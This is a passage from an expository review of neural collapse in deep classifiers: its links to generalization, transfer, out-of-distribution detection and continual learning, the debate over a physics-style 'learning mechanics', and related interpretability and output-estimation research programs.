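They also measured robustness to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. For 100 test images per pair, they used a method called DeepFool to search for the smallest alteration that changes the prediction. The required alteration, measured relative to the length of the image vector, grew by a median of 0.025 and an average of 0.245 during the terminal phase. The average is about ten times the median, so a few pairs account for most of the average increase. DeepFool may also miss smaller alterations that would work.

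Collapse and performance therefore tend to improve over the same epochs. But the training loss, the size of the weights and often the learning rate change over those epochs too.

### Collapse on training data and on test data

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, distinguish three kinds of collapse. In each, the training set stays fixed while training continues indefinitely:

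- *Train collapse*: all training images of a class converge to one point.
- *Weak test collapse*: every new image converges to one of C points, possibly the wrong one.
- *Strong test collapse*: every new image converges to the point of its correct class.

Strong test collapse is unrealistic because it would require even a network trained on ten images to classify new images as well as the best possible classifier.

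Hui and colleagues trained ResNets, DenseNets and VGGs on five image datasets for 80,000 steps and computed the ratio of within-class to between-class variance for training and test images. The training ratio became very small in many runs but not all. The test ratio leveled off well above the training ratio for every combination of network and dataset. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show weak test collapse either.

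Misclassified images alone are enough to keep the test ratio above zero. If ten classes form a simplex and every test image lies exactly on one of the ten points, but 10% are spread evenly over the wrong points, the test ratio is 0.27. With 5% errors it is 0.12. A lower test ratio is therefore partly another measure of higher accuracy, and Hui and colleagues warn against treating it as a cause.

Hui and colleagues also varied the size of the training set. As it grew from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the test ratio of a ResNet-18 fell, but the training ratio rose. So less collapse on the training data went with better performance on new data. Larger training sets may simply take longer to collapse, since Hui and colleagues expect the training ratio to reach zero for every size if training never stops.

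Collapse on the training set is not sufficient for good test accuracy, because networks also collapse on random labels. It isn't necessary either, because, as Hui and colleagues point out, networks trained for less than one epoch can perform as well as networks that fit their training set completely.

### Suppressing collapse

Correlations don't establish a cause, even among the small language models that differed only in random seed. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) intervened on collapse in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and subtracted from the loss a multiple of the within-class spread relative to the distance between class means, so that scattered features lowered the loss.

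The relative spread dropped briefly, then rose for the rest of training, and the angles between class means drifted away from those of a simplex. Training and validation accuracy stayed about the same as without the intervention. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' optimizer experiments, in which validation accuracy hardly changed as collapse became more complete.

The result comes from one network trained on one dataset, and the network was probably not very accurate. In a related CIFAR-10 experiment by Han and colleagues, the best validation accuracy was about 78%, while the ResNet-18 in the 2020 study reached 89% on the test set. Collapse could still matter for the last few percentage points of accuracy.

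Han and colleagues also studied *grokking*, in which a network fits its training set early but predicts new examples correctly only much later. In a two-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the relative spread had already begun to fall while the network was only memorizing. The sharp change when generalization began was in the curvature of the loss in the last layer, scaled by the size of the weights. They propose that low curvature matters for generalization and that collapse is one way to reach low curvature. When they penalized low curvature throughout training, validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 60%. But this penalty conflicts with cross-entropy, as they acknowledge, so it may have harmed accuracy in other ways.

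### From training classes to new classes

In transfer learning, a network trained on one task supplies the features for another, often with a new linear classifier on top. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse explains why this can work with very few examples. For each pair of classes, they use V, the average within-class variance divided by the squared distance between the class means. This standard ratio also appears in Wu and Papyan's variability measure.

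Their argument has three steps. The first concerns new images of the training classes, for which, with high probability,

V_new ≤ (V_train + B)(1 + A)²

A and B reflect how far averages over the training images are from the true averages, relative to the distance between the class means. If the images are independent draws, both typically shrink as 1/√m, where m is the number of images per class. With V_train = 0 and A = B = 0.1, the bound on V_new is 0.12. The bound is consistent with the absence of collapse on test data, because V_new approaches zero only as the training set grows, and Hui and colleagues keep the training set fixed.

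The second step extends the bound to new classes. It assumes that the training classes and the new classes are random draws from the same population of classes, which would be false for an animal classifier applied to X-rays. Under this assumption, the expected V for two new classes exceeds the average for the training classes by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√l, where l is the number of training classes. The proof also needs a minimum distance between the means of any two classes, including new ones, and Galanti and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees this.

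The last step turns V into an error rate. If a classifier picks the nearest class mean, estimated from n examples for each of k new classes, its expected error is at most

16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n)

For five classes with five examples each, the bound is 76.8V. Guessing gives an error of 80%, so the bound is useful only if V is below about 0.01. Galanti and colleagues derive tighter bounds for features with a symmetric or Gaussian distribution.

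They trained convolutional networks on 5 to 60 classes and then fitted a linear classifier to five new classes. With more training classes, V on the new classes fell and accuracy rose, but V on the training classes tended to rise because the training task became harder. Better transfer therefore went with more collapse on the new classes and less on the training classes. In the comparison with other methods, a wide ResNet reached 72% accuracy on Mini-ImageNet with five examples per class.

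Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, found a similar split. They froze ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-100 and computed NC1 for their features on CIFAR-10. Networks with lower values transferred better to CIFAR-10 and to pictures of aircraft, textures and pets. NC1 on the original training data predicted transfer less reliably. More varied features transferred better only up to a point, since random features are also varied but transfer poorly.

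Performance on a new task should correlate somewhat with collapse on that task's classes, because a linear classifier can easily tell tight, well-separated classes apart. This correlation doesn't show that collapsing the original classes helps.

### What collapsed features may lose

Collapse can remove the differences that a new task needs. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, with one feature for species and another for color, and the new task is to tell black animals from white ones. Both species come in both colors, so color varies within each class. Full collapse removes that variation and makes the color feature the same for every animal, so no new classifier could recover color from these features.

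Before that limit, how well a classifier can recover the color depends on how much the color difference shrinks relative to the noise. If training divides both by 100, the within-class variance falls 10,000-fold, but a classifier with a weight 100 times as large recovers the color as well as before. If training instead divides the color difference by 1,000 and the noise by 100, the values are ±0.001 with noise of 0.002, and the best classifier is wrong 31% of the time. NC1 is very small in both cases.

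Hui and colleagues give a similar example in which a network learns to sort ten kinds of images into animals and objects, with five kinds in each group. If the network maps every image to one of two points, a new classifier trained to identify all ten kinds from those points can get at most two of them right, or 20%.

In a related experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images from eight classes, labeled only as animals or objects. They saved copies of the network at several stages of training, then fine-tuned each copy on 10,000 other images with the eight original labels. Copies with more collapse on the training data reached lower test accuracy. The same happened with a fully connected network that first learned to separate odd from even MNIST digits, although that test set had only 100 images. In both experiments the copies differed in both collapse and training time,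 so other effects of long training could explain the decline.

Yang and colleagues found a counterexample by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five and training a ResNet-18 on them. If the features had fully collapsed to five points, a new classifier could have reached at most 50% accuracy on the original classes. But when they clustered the last-layer features into ten groups and trained a linear classifier on those groups, it was about as accurate as one trained on the original labels. Small differences within the merged classes had survived, as in the first version of the color example.

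### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A deployed network may receive images that belong to none of its classes. Tight clusters should make such images easier to detect, because images from outside the classes are less likely to fall inside a tight cluster. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) report in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* that more collapse improves detection but harms transfer learning. They added two layers with fixed simplex weights to the end of each network to encourage collapse there, and a penalty to keep the features of the earlier layers apart.

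The table gives their results for a VGG-17 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, averaged over eight other datasets. The last column is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

| Features used | NC1 | Error on new tasks | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the added layers | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| After the added layers | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
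| Ordinary VGG-17 | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |

The first two rows show the trade-off, but they compare different depths of one network, and depth affects other things besides collapse. The ordinary network does not fit the trade-off, since its features are more collapsed than those in the first row but worse for detection. In a small vision transformer, the method also improved detection, although NC1 was slightly higher than in the ordinary version.

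A comparison at the same depth is more informative about transfer. When Harun and colleagues replaced batch normalization with a method that does not depend on the other images in the batch, NC1 in the earlier layers rose from 1.40 to 2.18 and the error on new tasks fell from 52.0% to 41.9%, while the error on the original classes barely changed. The new normalization could also have helped transfer directly.

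*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses the geometry of collapse to detect unfamiliar inputs without retraining the network. If the means of ten classes form a simplex with a squared distance of K² between corners, an image at one corner has a squared distance of 0 to one mean and K² to each of the other nine. The variance of these squared distances is 0.09K⁴. An image at the center is equally far from all ten means, so the variance is zero. *MahaVar* therefore adds this variance to a standard score based on the distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for the within-class spread in each direction.

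On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, the added term reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 47.4% to 44.7%. It also raised the probability that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one from 87.8% to 88.6%. That gain was about 1.2 points for the two networks with more features than classes, but only 0.3 for a vision transformer, whose 768 features are too few for a simplex of 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, a simple nearest-neighbor method ranked images slightly better. Kim and Yoon's results show that the geometry is useful for detection, but they did not vary collapse itself, so they did not test whether more collapse would improve detection.

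### Learning tasks one after another

A network that learns a series of tasks often loses its ability to do the earlier ones. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, distinguish two kinds of forgetting. *Shallow forgetting* is a drop in the accuracy of the network's own output on an old task. *Deep forgetting* is a drop in the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on the network's features for that task.

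One study divided three image datasets into ten tasks each and trained ResNets and a vision transformer on the tasks in order, while replaying stored examples from earlier tasks. A small store was enough to keep the old classes linearly separable, but a much larger store was needed for the networks' own outputs to classify them accurately. The gap between separability and output accuracy closed only when nearly all the old data were available.

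Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute this gap partly to collapse. Suppose the stored examples of two old classes have collapsed to (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A classifier that takes the sign of x + wy is correct on both for any w, so the stored examples provide no basis for choosing w. But new images of the first class still vary in y, and the classifier gets one at (1, −2) right with w = 0 and wrong with w = 1.

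To test this, they built linear classifiers from the true means and covariances of the classes and then substituted estimates from the stored examples. Both substitutions lowered accuracy. This supports the explanation, but they did not train networks in which the stored examples stay spread out.

Without replay, the class means of old tasks soon lose almost all of their component in the directions that separate the current classes. The means of classes that the network has never seen also have almost no component in those directions, so old classes come to resemble unfamiliar inputs. In one theoretical account, what remains of the old class means lies in other directions, where weight decay slowly erases it.

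### What an experiment would need to vary

To show that collapse affects performance, an experiment would have to change the degree of collapse while keeping the data, the training time and the final training loss the same. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) compares ResNet-18s with and without a penalty on collapse, but the network without the penalty trained for 400 epochs on 50,000 images, and the one with it trained for 250 epochs on 40,000. A difference in accuracy could therefore come from the penalty, the training time or the amount of data.

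Any single way of changing collapse has side effects, so the experiment should use several, such as a penalty on tight clusters, a different normalization and a different form of weight decay. It should both strengthen and weaken collapse, to several degrees. If accuracy changed with NC1 in the same way under all the methods, side effects would be an unlikely explanation. The experiment should also vary within-class spread and the angles between class means separately, because the penalty Han and colleagues used changed both. Each setting would need many random seeds, because the gains in the 2020 study were often only a few dozen test images.

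A test of transfer should include some new tasks that depend on differences within the original classes, such as color in the cat and dog example, and some that don't. If collapse harms transfer by discarding these differences, it should lower accuracy mainly on the tasks that depend on them.

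## The argument over what such regularities explain

Measurements of neural collapse summarize a trained network in a few numbers, and researchers disagree about how much these numbers can explain. Some look for simple laws that connect aggregate quantities, as thermodynamics connects the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Others practice *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the internal steps by which a trained network produces its answers.

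Networks trained to add numbers in a cycle, as on a 12-hour clock where 9 + 5 = 2, illustrate the difference. Researchers who examined the inner workings of such networks found that they can represent each number as an angle. On the clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The sum is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, and 2 is at 60 degrees. This finding describes an algorithm for computing the answer. If the network has collapsed, 9 + 5 and 1 + 1 have nearly the same features because both answers are 2, but that is true whatever algorithm the network uses.

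### Learning mechanics

In a paper of April 2026, Simon and colleagues argue that the search for aggregate laws is starting to succeed. They call the emerging theory *learning mechanics* and want it to

- start from the actual training procedure
- make quantitative mathematical statements
- make predictions that simple experiments can test
- cover training, representations and final weights in a single picture
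- be intuitive
- be useful in practice
- state clearly where it stops applying

They cite neural collapse as one of the laws that support this program, and it meets some of the criteria. The unconstrained features model gives exact angles, and Fang and colleagues used it to predict minority collapse before anyone had reported it. But that model leaves out the inputs, and each proof for whole networks covers only a special case. The practical benefits, such as saving parameters by fixing the last layer to a simplex, are also modest.

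Simon and colleagues compare empirical regularities such as neural collapse and the edge of stability to Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which scientists found in measurements long before anyone derived them from deeper principles. They compare deep linear networks to the hydrogen atom, a simple case that theorists can solve exactly, and infinite width to the limit of infinitely many particles, in which physicists derive the ideal gas law. Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, likewise expects tools from the physics of complex systems to explain how large networks learn.

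Networks are easier to study than gases in one respect, because researchers can record every weight and activation and know the rule that changes the weights. The obstacle is that the interactions are complex. Infinite limits help only if a real network behaves like a noisy, finite approximation of an infinite one, which Simon and colleagues call the *Discretization Hypothesis*. The hypothesis would be false if finite size provided a general benefit that infinite size could not.

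They don't expect learning mechanics to replace mechanistic interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology. Interpretability researchers often assume, for example, that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space. Learning mechanics could establish when training produces such directions. Interpretability researchers also find phenomena for learning mechanics to explain, such as the angles in the clock example.

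### The critics and the replies

In *Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, LawrenceC (2026) finds the case for such a theory stronger than the case for its usefulness. LawrenceC argues that learning mechanics has so far mostly explained patterns that researchers already knew.

The main exception is μP, a set of rules for adjusting a network's settings to its width. The rules write the learning rate as

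η = η₀ · width^c

and choose the exponent c so that features keep changing during training however wide the network is. If c is −1, a learning rate of 0.004 that works best at width 256 becomes 0.00025 at width 4,096. Engineers can therefore tune a small network and reuse the result on a large one. LawrenceC objects that one can also find such rules by experiment or derive them from a toy model, and adds that engineers have not found the theory useful for large language models.

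The charge of explaining only known patterns is too strong. Minority collapse and the size of the swings in the central flow were new predictions that experiments confirmed, though neither is a practical application. LawrenceC soon softened part of the verdict. According to PulseAugur's *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a summary of the follow-up post, LawrenceC found the work on infinite limits in which features change more compelling than before.

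The review also objects that learning mechanics does not try to recover the algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a network. Simon and colleagues accept this limit, since they leave questions of meaning to interpretability. The disagreement is partly about whether a theory with this limit should be called a "scientific theory of deep learning".

The weak applications matter less if one expects the field to be at an early stage. A commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, another of LawrenceC's posts, compares today's theorists to physicists before the Second World War who wanted to understand the sun. Their idealized models, useful limits and solution of the hydrogen atom each explained very little about the sun, but continued work of this kind eventually led to an explanation.

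LawrenceC replies that those physicists already knew much more. They knew from spectral lines that the sun contains hydrogen and helium. They also knew that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than one helium nucleus, which pointed to the source of the sun's energy. Deep learning theory has statistical relations comparable to the one between a star's mass and its brightness, but only a rudimentary account of how training produces capable networks. By this standard, neural collapse is also a statistical relation and not a mechanism.

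Other critics think the missing piece is a theory of data. A commenter on LawrenceC's review finds existing theory fairly impressive, and takes its weak connection to large language models as a sign that the explanation lies in the data. The commenter contrasts gas behavior, which many materials share, with the force needed to break a piece of metal, which depends on the particular sample. A related objection is that many useful laws, such as those for setting initial weights and learning rates, hold for both meaningful and garbage data, so they explain little about intelligent behavior.

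*The paper that killed deep learning theory* recounts a 2016 experiment that supports part of this objection. Zhang and colleagues trained the same kinds of networks on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The networks fitted both, and random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long. Only the networks trained on true labels could classify new images. An explanation that refers only to the network and the training algorithm cannot account for this difference, because both were the same in the two cases.

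LawrenceC answers that data alone cannot explain generalization either, because a rock does not generalize however much data one shows it. Simon and colleagues think that both theories are necessary and list a theory of natural data among their open problems. Defenders of mean-field theory add that it takes the data distribution as an input. Critics respond that it uses only coarse statistics of the data, which may not be enough to distinguish meaningful data from garbage.

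### Testing the gas analogy on neural collapse

At 300 kelvin and normal atmospheric pressure, one mole of either nitrogen or oxygen takes up about 24.6 liters. Pressure and temperature are useful because we can predict other quantities from them without knowing anything more about the molecules.

Collapse passes a similar test on the training set. In a fully collapsed network with classes of equal size, the number of classes and the gap between the correct class's logit and the others determine every probability and the loss. In the earlier example with three classes and a gap of 4.58, each training image has a loss of 0.02, whatever it shows.

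The analogy fails for new inputs. A 12-hour clock has 144 pairs of numbers to add, 12 for each answer. Suppose two networks train on the same 96 pairs, eight for each answer. One stores the 96 sums like a lookup table, and the other adds angles. Both can collapse to the same simplex with 12 corners and have the same values of NC1 to NC4. On the remaining 48 pairs, the network that adds angles is always right, while the other performs at chance and gets about four right.

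The same can happen with photographs. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network that recognizes the animals and a network that recognizes the ground can collapse identically, but they will classify a cow on a beach differently. Measuring the spread of features on new inputs could distinguish the two networks, but so could checking their answers on those inputs.

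People usually want to know which properties of an input a network uses, and neural collapse leaves this out. Gas laws also leave out most of what distinguishes nitrogen from oxygen, but those differences don't matter when calculating a volume.

### Which regularities depend on the data

Other regularities carry more information about the data. The table orders the main ones roughly from least to most.

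| Regularity | What mainly determines it | What one can infer about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Conserved differences between layers | Architecture and starting weights | Nothing |
| Sharpness near 2/η | Learning rate | Very little |
| Simplex of class means | Number of classes | Number of classes |
| Arrangement for unequal classes | Class sizes | Which classes are common |
| Collapsed features in regression | Covariance of the targets | How many independent quantities the targets contain |
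| Geometry of next-token prediction | Which tokens can follow each context | Part of the structure of the language |
| Neural feature ansatz | Input directions that affect the output | Which differences between inputs the network uses |

Measuring the average gradient outer product G could distinguish the two clock networks. Suppose each number enters the network as 12 inputs, one equal to 1 and the rest to 0. In the simplest version of the angle algorithm, the output depends on each number only through the sine and cosine of one angle, so G has at most four nonzero directions, two for each number. In a network that stores the sums, G can have many more. If the neural feature ansatz holds, this difference also appears in the first layer's weights, but the ansatz does not predict which algorithm a network will learn.

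The information floor for token categories also depends on the data, because it is higher when the context more strongly determines the choice between tokens.

Neural scaling laws come closest to being useful in the way a gas law is. Within a family of networks, test loss falls as a power of compute, dataset size and parameter count, so engineers can predict the loss of a large network from the losses of smaller ones. If the loss is proportional to dataset size raised to the power −0.1, ten times as much data lowers it by 21%. With an exponent of −0.05, the same increase lowers it by 11%.

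Researchers widely attribute these exponents to structure in the data, but Simon and colleagues note that architecture and optimizer may also affect them. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks before training. Predicting them would require identifying which properties of the data matter, so it would also be a good test of a theory of data.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

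If networks with different designs end up with similar representations, a law that ignores those design differences becomes more plausible. Physicists have a precedent in universality, where very different materials behave alike near a phase transition because most microscopic details stop mattering at large scales.

The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks converge on a common representation of the world as they grow and improve, even when some learn from images and others from text. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated the similarity scores by shuffling examples (see the first section), the agreement that remained was mainly about which examples are near neighbors.

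Shuffling removes agreement due to chance, but not agreement that comes from shared labels. One common score compares the dot products between all pairs of inputs in one network with those in another. If two networks have fully collapsed on the same ten classes, these dot products depend only on the labels, so the score is 1 even if the networks use different cues or the labels are random. With 1,000 images spread evenly over the classes, the score after shuffling is only about 0.009, so calibrating against it barely reduces the apparent agreement. Comparing only images of the same class would avoid this problem.

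Two wide, untrained networks of the same design also agree closely, because the similarity between two inputs in such a network depends on the architecture and the inputs but hardly on the particular random weights. Shuffling does not remove this agreement either, so only a comparison with untrained networks can show how much training adds. This matters less when comparing vision models with language models, which differ in both design and inputs.

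The remaining agreement between vision and language models is the most interesting evidence, but its cause is uncertain. For deep linear networks, theorists have proved that SGD itself can make representations converge. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that in more realistic settings the common structure may come from the data. In that case, they remark, research on trained networks may really be research on data. To separate these causes, one could vary the training procedure and the structure of the data one at a time.

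### Mean-field theory

Several research programs look for descriptions of trained networks that are coarser than a list of weights but capture more of what a network has learned than the simplex does. *Adaptive mean-field theory* treats neurons like particles in a gas. In a very wide network, one neuron hardly affects the total output, but the total output determines how each neuron should respond. Theorists look for a self-consistent distribution of neurons, meaning that when each neuron responds to the output of the whole population, the population still has that distribution. Unlike the lazy limit, this limit allows features to change.

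The commenter who drew the comparison with the sun reports that mean-field theory reproduces the correct algorithm for cyclic addition, while the theory of lazy training does not. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* discusses a mean-field analysis of grokking on this task as a case where the predictions of singular learning theory, a rival account based on the geometry of the loss near its minima, appear to fail.

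*generalization and infinite width* describes a more general result, that very wide networks generalize poorly in the standard limit but "as well as possible" in the mean-field limit. The result requires neurons with bounded outputs, and its bounds can worsen very quickly with depth. Much of this work also assumes Bayesian learning, in which the weights are drawn at random from a distribution that favors a good fit. Weights learned by gradient descent need not follow that distribution.

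### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to adapt *renormalization*, a method physicists use to move from a detailed description to a coarser one. Each step averages over the finest details and then rescales what is left. If each step halves a detail's influence, about 0.1% of that influence remains after ten steps, and physicists call the detail irrelevant. If each step instead multiplies the influence by 1.2, it grows about sixfold over ten steps, and they call the detail relevant.

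Interpretability tools already work at a particular level of detail, often without justification. For example, a small sparse autoencoder may have one dictionary entry for scientists in general, while a larger autoencoder has separate entries for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and colleagues want to match a tool's level of detail to the scales at which the network organizes information, and to bound the error from ignoring anything finer. They do not claim that networks obey renormalization in the strict sense used in physics.

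The main difficulty is measuring relevance. Greenspan and colleagues suggest that a network may treat directions in which activations vary little as irrelevant. But variance alone may be a poor measure, since Li and colleagues found in an experiment with Pythia-1B that the ten directions with the most variance were not needed to answer science questions. Similarly, collapse shrinks the variation within a class, even though a later task may depend on that variation.

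Much of the group works at the organization Principles of Intelligence, which Greenspan describes as having three teams. One develops theory, one builds interpretability tools, and one makes synthetic datasets whose structure is known in advance, so the other two teams can check their results.

### Estimating outputs from structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) drops the requirement that people understand the explanation. Its *Competing with sampling* describes a search for algorithms that estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. One intended use is to estimate the probability of catastrophic outputs that are too rare to find by sampling.

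For example, suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm match the accuracy of N random samples in about the time it takes to run the network N times. The explanation must be no longer than a constant multiple of the network's list of parameters. The algorithm must answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

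The estimate must also follow from the network's structure. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling gives an estimated average of about 1. ARC's algorithm would count those hundred outputs but would not extrapolate to other inputs unless the explanation included a reason to expect similar outputs.

One simple method of this kind treats each layer's activations as jointly Gaussian and calculates their means and covariances one layer at a time, much like the first section's calculation for wide random networks. Training can make this approximation inaccurate by creating dependence between weights, which the explanation would have to account for. Neural collapse could be part of such an explanation for the training inputs, but the clock example shows that it would not determine the outputs for new inputs.

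In 2025, ARC found a structural algorithm that competes with sampling at estimating how much of a space satisfies many random linear inequalities at once. It also reported progress on random networks and on trained networks with two layers. For trained networks in general, ARC conjectures that an algorithm could explain the network by recording its structure as it forms during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.
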